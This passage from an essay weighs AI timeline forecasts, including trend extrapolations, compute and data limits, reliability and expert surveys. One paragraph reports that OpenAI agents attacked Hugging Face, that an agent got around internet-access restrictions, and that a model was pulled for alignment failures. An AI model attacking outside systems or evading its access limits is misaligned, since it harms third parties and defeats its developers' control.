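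The group still argues for faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a steady pace never becomes infinite. The group also thinks going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

The argument about infinite horizons establishes only what the curve must look like if such an AI arrives at a finite date. It isn't a reason to think that one will arrive, or evidence that the curve has started to bend upward. The argument about skills is better, but nobody has measured whether it is true of AI. The choice of curve has a large effect on forecasts. In December 2025, replacing the faster curve with a plain exponential moved Kokotajlo's forecast date for an automated coder back five years, to 2034.

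METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the same criticism of the newer model. Changing one number, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa of METR therefore built a model that has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that AI never automates all of AI research and that people remain the bottleneck on the rest. If AI does a share $f$ of the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the others, and their work goes $1/(1-f)$ times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50% automation and 100 times as fast at 99%.

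Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed", so the forecast depends less on one odd curve. But he defines a wall as slower growth in computing power and staff from about 2030, with nobody finding a new way to use resources well. Many sceptics expect exactly that. He also says he can't test the model on past data, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025.

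The two sides disagree about whether such models are worth having. titotal doesn't want people to base life decisions on them and prefers plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that people can't avoid betting on a date. Someone who starts law school, even without having thought about AI, is betting that lawyers will still have work in ten years. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on LessWrong, praises titotal's technical work but calls the philosophical conclusions overconfident.

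A rough model is useful here if it shows how wide the range is. It does harm if readers remember only the median.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

According to Epoch AI, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In 2024, Epoch estimated that this growth could continue until about 2030, when a training run could use about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's did. It expected electricity and chip production to be the tightest limits.

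Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, which was 77% more than in 2025. Four more years of such growth would bring the figure to $7 trillion, or about 6% of today's world output. Investors would pay that much only if they expected enormous revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that the revenue of leading AI companies was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, which would take it to $100 trillion by the end of 2031. The group treats this as weak evidence that very capable AI is coming. But the revenue of any company that grows faster than the economy, such as a coffee chain growing by 15% a year, will exceed world output if the trend is extended far enough, so such a projection does not by itself show that superintelligence is coming.

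A data centre sixteen times as large as the biggest one today would need about as much power as 15 nuclear reactors. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, but each site needs a grid connection or its own power station. These take years to build, as do new chip factories. The next two years are therefore fairly predictable, because companies have already ordered most of what they will use.

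**Data.** Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Progress has continued so far, partly because models now also learn from problems whose answers a computer can check. Lifland still expects data shortages to push his dates back somewhat, because the model doesn't treat data separately.

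**Algorithms.** Algorithmic progress is the most important input and the hardest to forecast, because nobody knows when ideas will run out. METR assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that algorithms become 5 times as efficient each year, for a combined 13-fold. If growth in computing power fell to 1.25-fold and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the total would still grow 6.25-fold a year, and each doubling would take only 1.4 times as long. In practice, algorithmic progress would slow too, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

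Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. He argues that companies recently gained a lot by expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, but that such an expansion will soon be too expensive to repeat. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total cost. Once it uses half the budget, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave the same reason for thinking a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress won't slow in 2026, but it doesn't cover later years.

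Most of these estimates suggest that growth in inputs will slow sometime between 2027 and the early 2030s. This slowdown affects a forecast of automated AI research in 2035 much more than a forecast for 2027. If AI hasn't automated its own research by about 2030, the yearly chance that it will do so should probably fall.

Companies can also stop before they run out of resources. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It paused more training in September, when an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Zvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI then pulled GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned release, because of alignment failures, meaning the model didn't reliably do what its developers intended.

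These pauses have been short, and a successor soon followed. Zvi's *AI #197* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. But the pauses show that a trend can break for reasons that studying chips or data would not reveal. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made all its forecasts conditional on companies going as fast as technically possible. If it gave an event a 60% chance on that condition, and there were a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent the event, the overall chance would be 42%.

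### Reliability and real-world effects

Even if the curves continue, they may measure the wrong thing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks make errors that more data and computing power won't remove. In 2025 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised METR's chart partly because it counts a 50% success rate as good enough, a rate few employers would accept from an accountant.

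A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but by METR's formula it should succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about five minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 20 seconds. The 20-second figure is probably too low, because a few odd failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve of success rate against task length. Still, the model is much further from replacing a careful professional than the 12-hour figure suggests.

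But reliability is also improving. If the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon doubles whenever the 50% horizon does, and at one doubling every four months it would grow from 20 seconds to an hour in two and a half years. Marcus's objection would then be a reason to move the forecast later, but not to reject it, unless some errors really are permanent.

Errors also matter less in work that can be checked. If an AI writes a program correctly half the time and a test catches every mistake, ten independent attempts will produce at least one working program 99.9% of the time. More attempts don't help when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. Much of AI research can be tested quickly, but there is no quick test for whether a research topic was a good choice.

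Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's abilities may grow quickly, but they doubt that its effects will grow as fast. They point out that people first have to turn new methods into products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to rebuild them around small motors instead of one central steam engine. Hospitals and courts may be even slower to adopt AI, because a mistake there can ruin someone's life.

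This is a strong argument against forecasts that the whole economy will change within a year or two, but a weaker one against the claim that AI will soon automate AI research. An AI company can give its newest model to all its engineers the day it is ready, without asking a regulator or rebuilding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that hospitals will adopt AI slowly, even if the AI Futures Project is right that AI research will soon be automated.

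### Forecasts that don't start from a curve

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation makes people expect too little. He thinks it works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. But there is no trend to extend for tasks that AI can't do at all, and people tend to assume that future AI will be a better version of what they have now.

In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could only do jobs for which a programmer could write down the rules. Language models later learned many jobs without anyone writing rules. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do, and didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

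Erdil has the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of work that language models could affect, assumes that automating 23% of that work would be worthwhile, and applies a cost saving of about 15%. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for slightly better language models but not for whatever AI exists in 2034.

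His alternative starts with the brain, which shows how much computing is enough for human intelligence. If the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, it performs about $10^{24}$ in the billion seconds before a person turns 30. AI companies already use more than that to train a model, and for most tasks they have at least as much data as a person does. So they must still need a better learning algorithm. Evolution produced one, and Erdil estimates that this took the equivalent of fewer than $10^{45}$ operations.

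He then assumes that researchers will find an algorithm this good before the total computation they have used reaches $10^{45}$ operations, with an equal chance at each remaining power of ten. They have used at most about $10^{30}$ operations so far, and he expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That covers 3 of the remaining 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this because the model might be wrong, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He considers 10% too low, because companies could make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

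Erdil is right that a list of today's abilities is a poor guide to those of the next decade. But his forecast also relies on extrapolation, since it assumes that a trend will continue and produce thousandfold growth by 2030. The even spread over powers of ten is a guess, too. His method is most useful for showing that human-level AI doesn't need an absurd amount of computing power. The date it gives is much less reliable, and it doesn't cover AI beyond human level.

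Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that machines can become far more intelligent than people and that someone will build such a machine if nobody stops them, but they don't predict when. In their book they compare this to an ice cube in hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Yudkowsky has long been sceptical of predictions about timing. In a 2017 essay he recalled that in 1901, two years before flying, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away.

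The objection that past curves prove nothing therefore doesn't apply to their argument. People who reject the argument have to dispute either that superintelligence is possible or that people would go on to build it. But the argument gives a government no way to decide whether to prepare for 2028 or 2080. The ice cube comparison works only if we already know the water is hot, and the physics of melting is far better established than any theory of how AI develops.

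### What expert panels expect

Panels of experts give later dates than the AI Futures Project, but they are often answering different questions.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every possible task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI beats nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
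| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can fully automate AI research | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The two answers from 2023 are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the researchers put the two events 69 years apart. As the AI Futures Project notes, the answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked how likely an event was by a given year or in which year it would reach a given probability. Nor is the median for the tasks a stable expert consensus, since it moved by 13 years from the 2060 given in the same survey a year earlier.

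The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2026 survey. To count as AGI, a system had to be better than 90% of professionals in each occupation, and most of the panel had to agree that it existed. The experts gave such a system an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it does. This implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on AI benchmarks.

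The panels' later dates conflict with the November forecast less than they seem to. A company could automate its own research in 2027 and still take years to build a system that beats nearly all lawyers, accountants and architects. A fast intelligence explosion would require this gap to be short. The panels also weren't asked about superintelligence, which would have to far exceed the best professionals.
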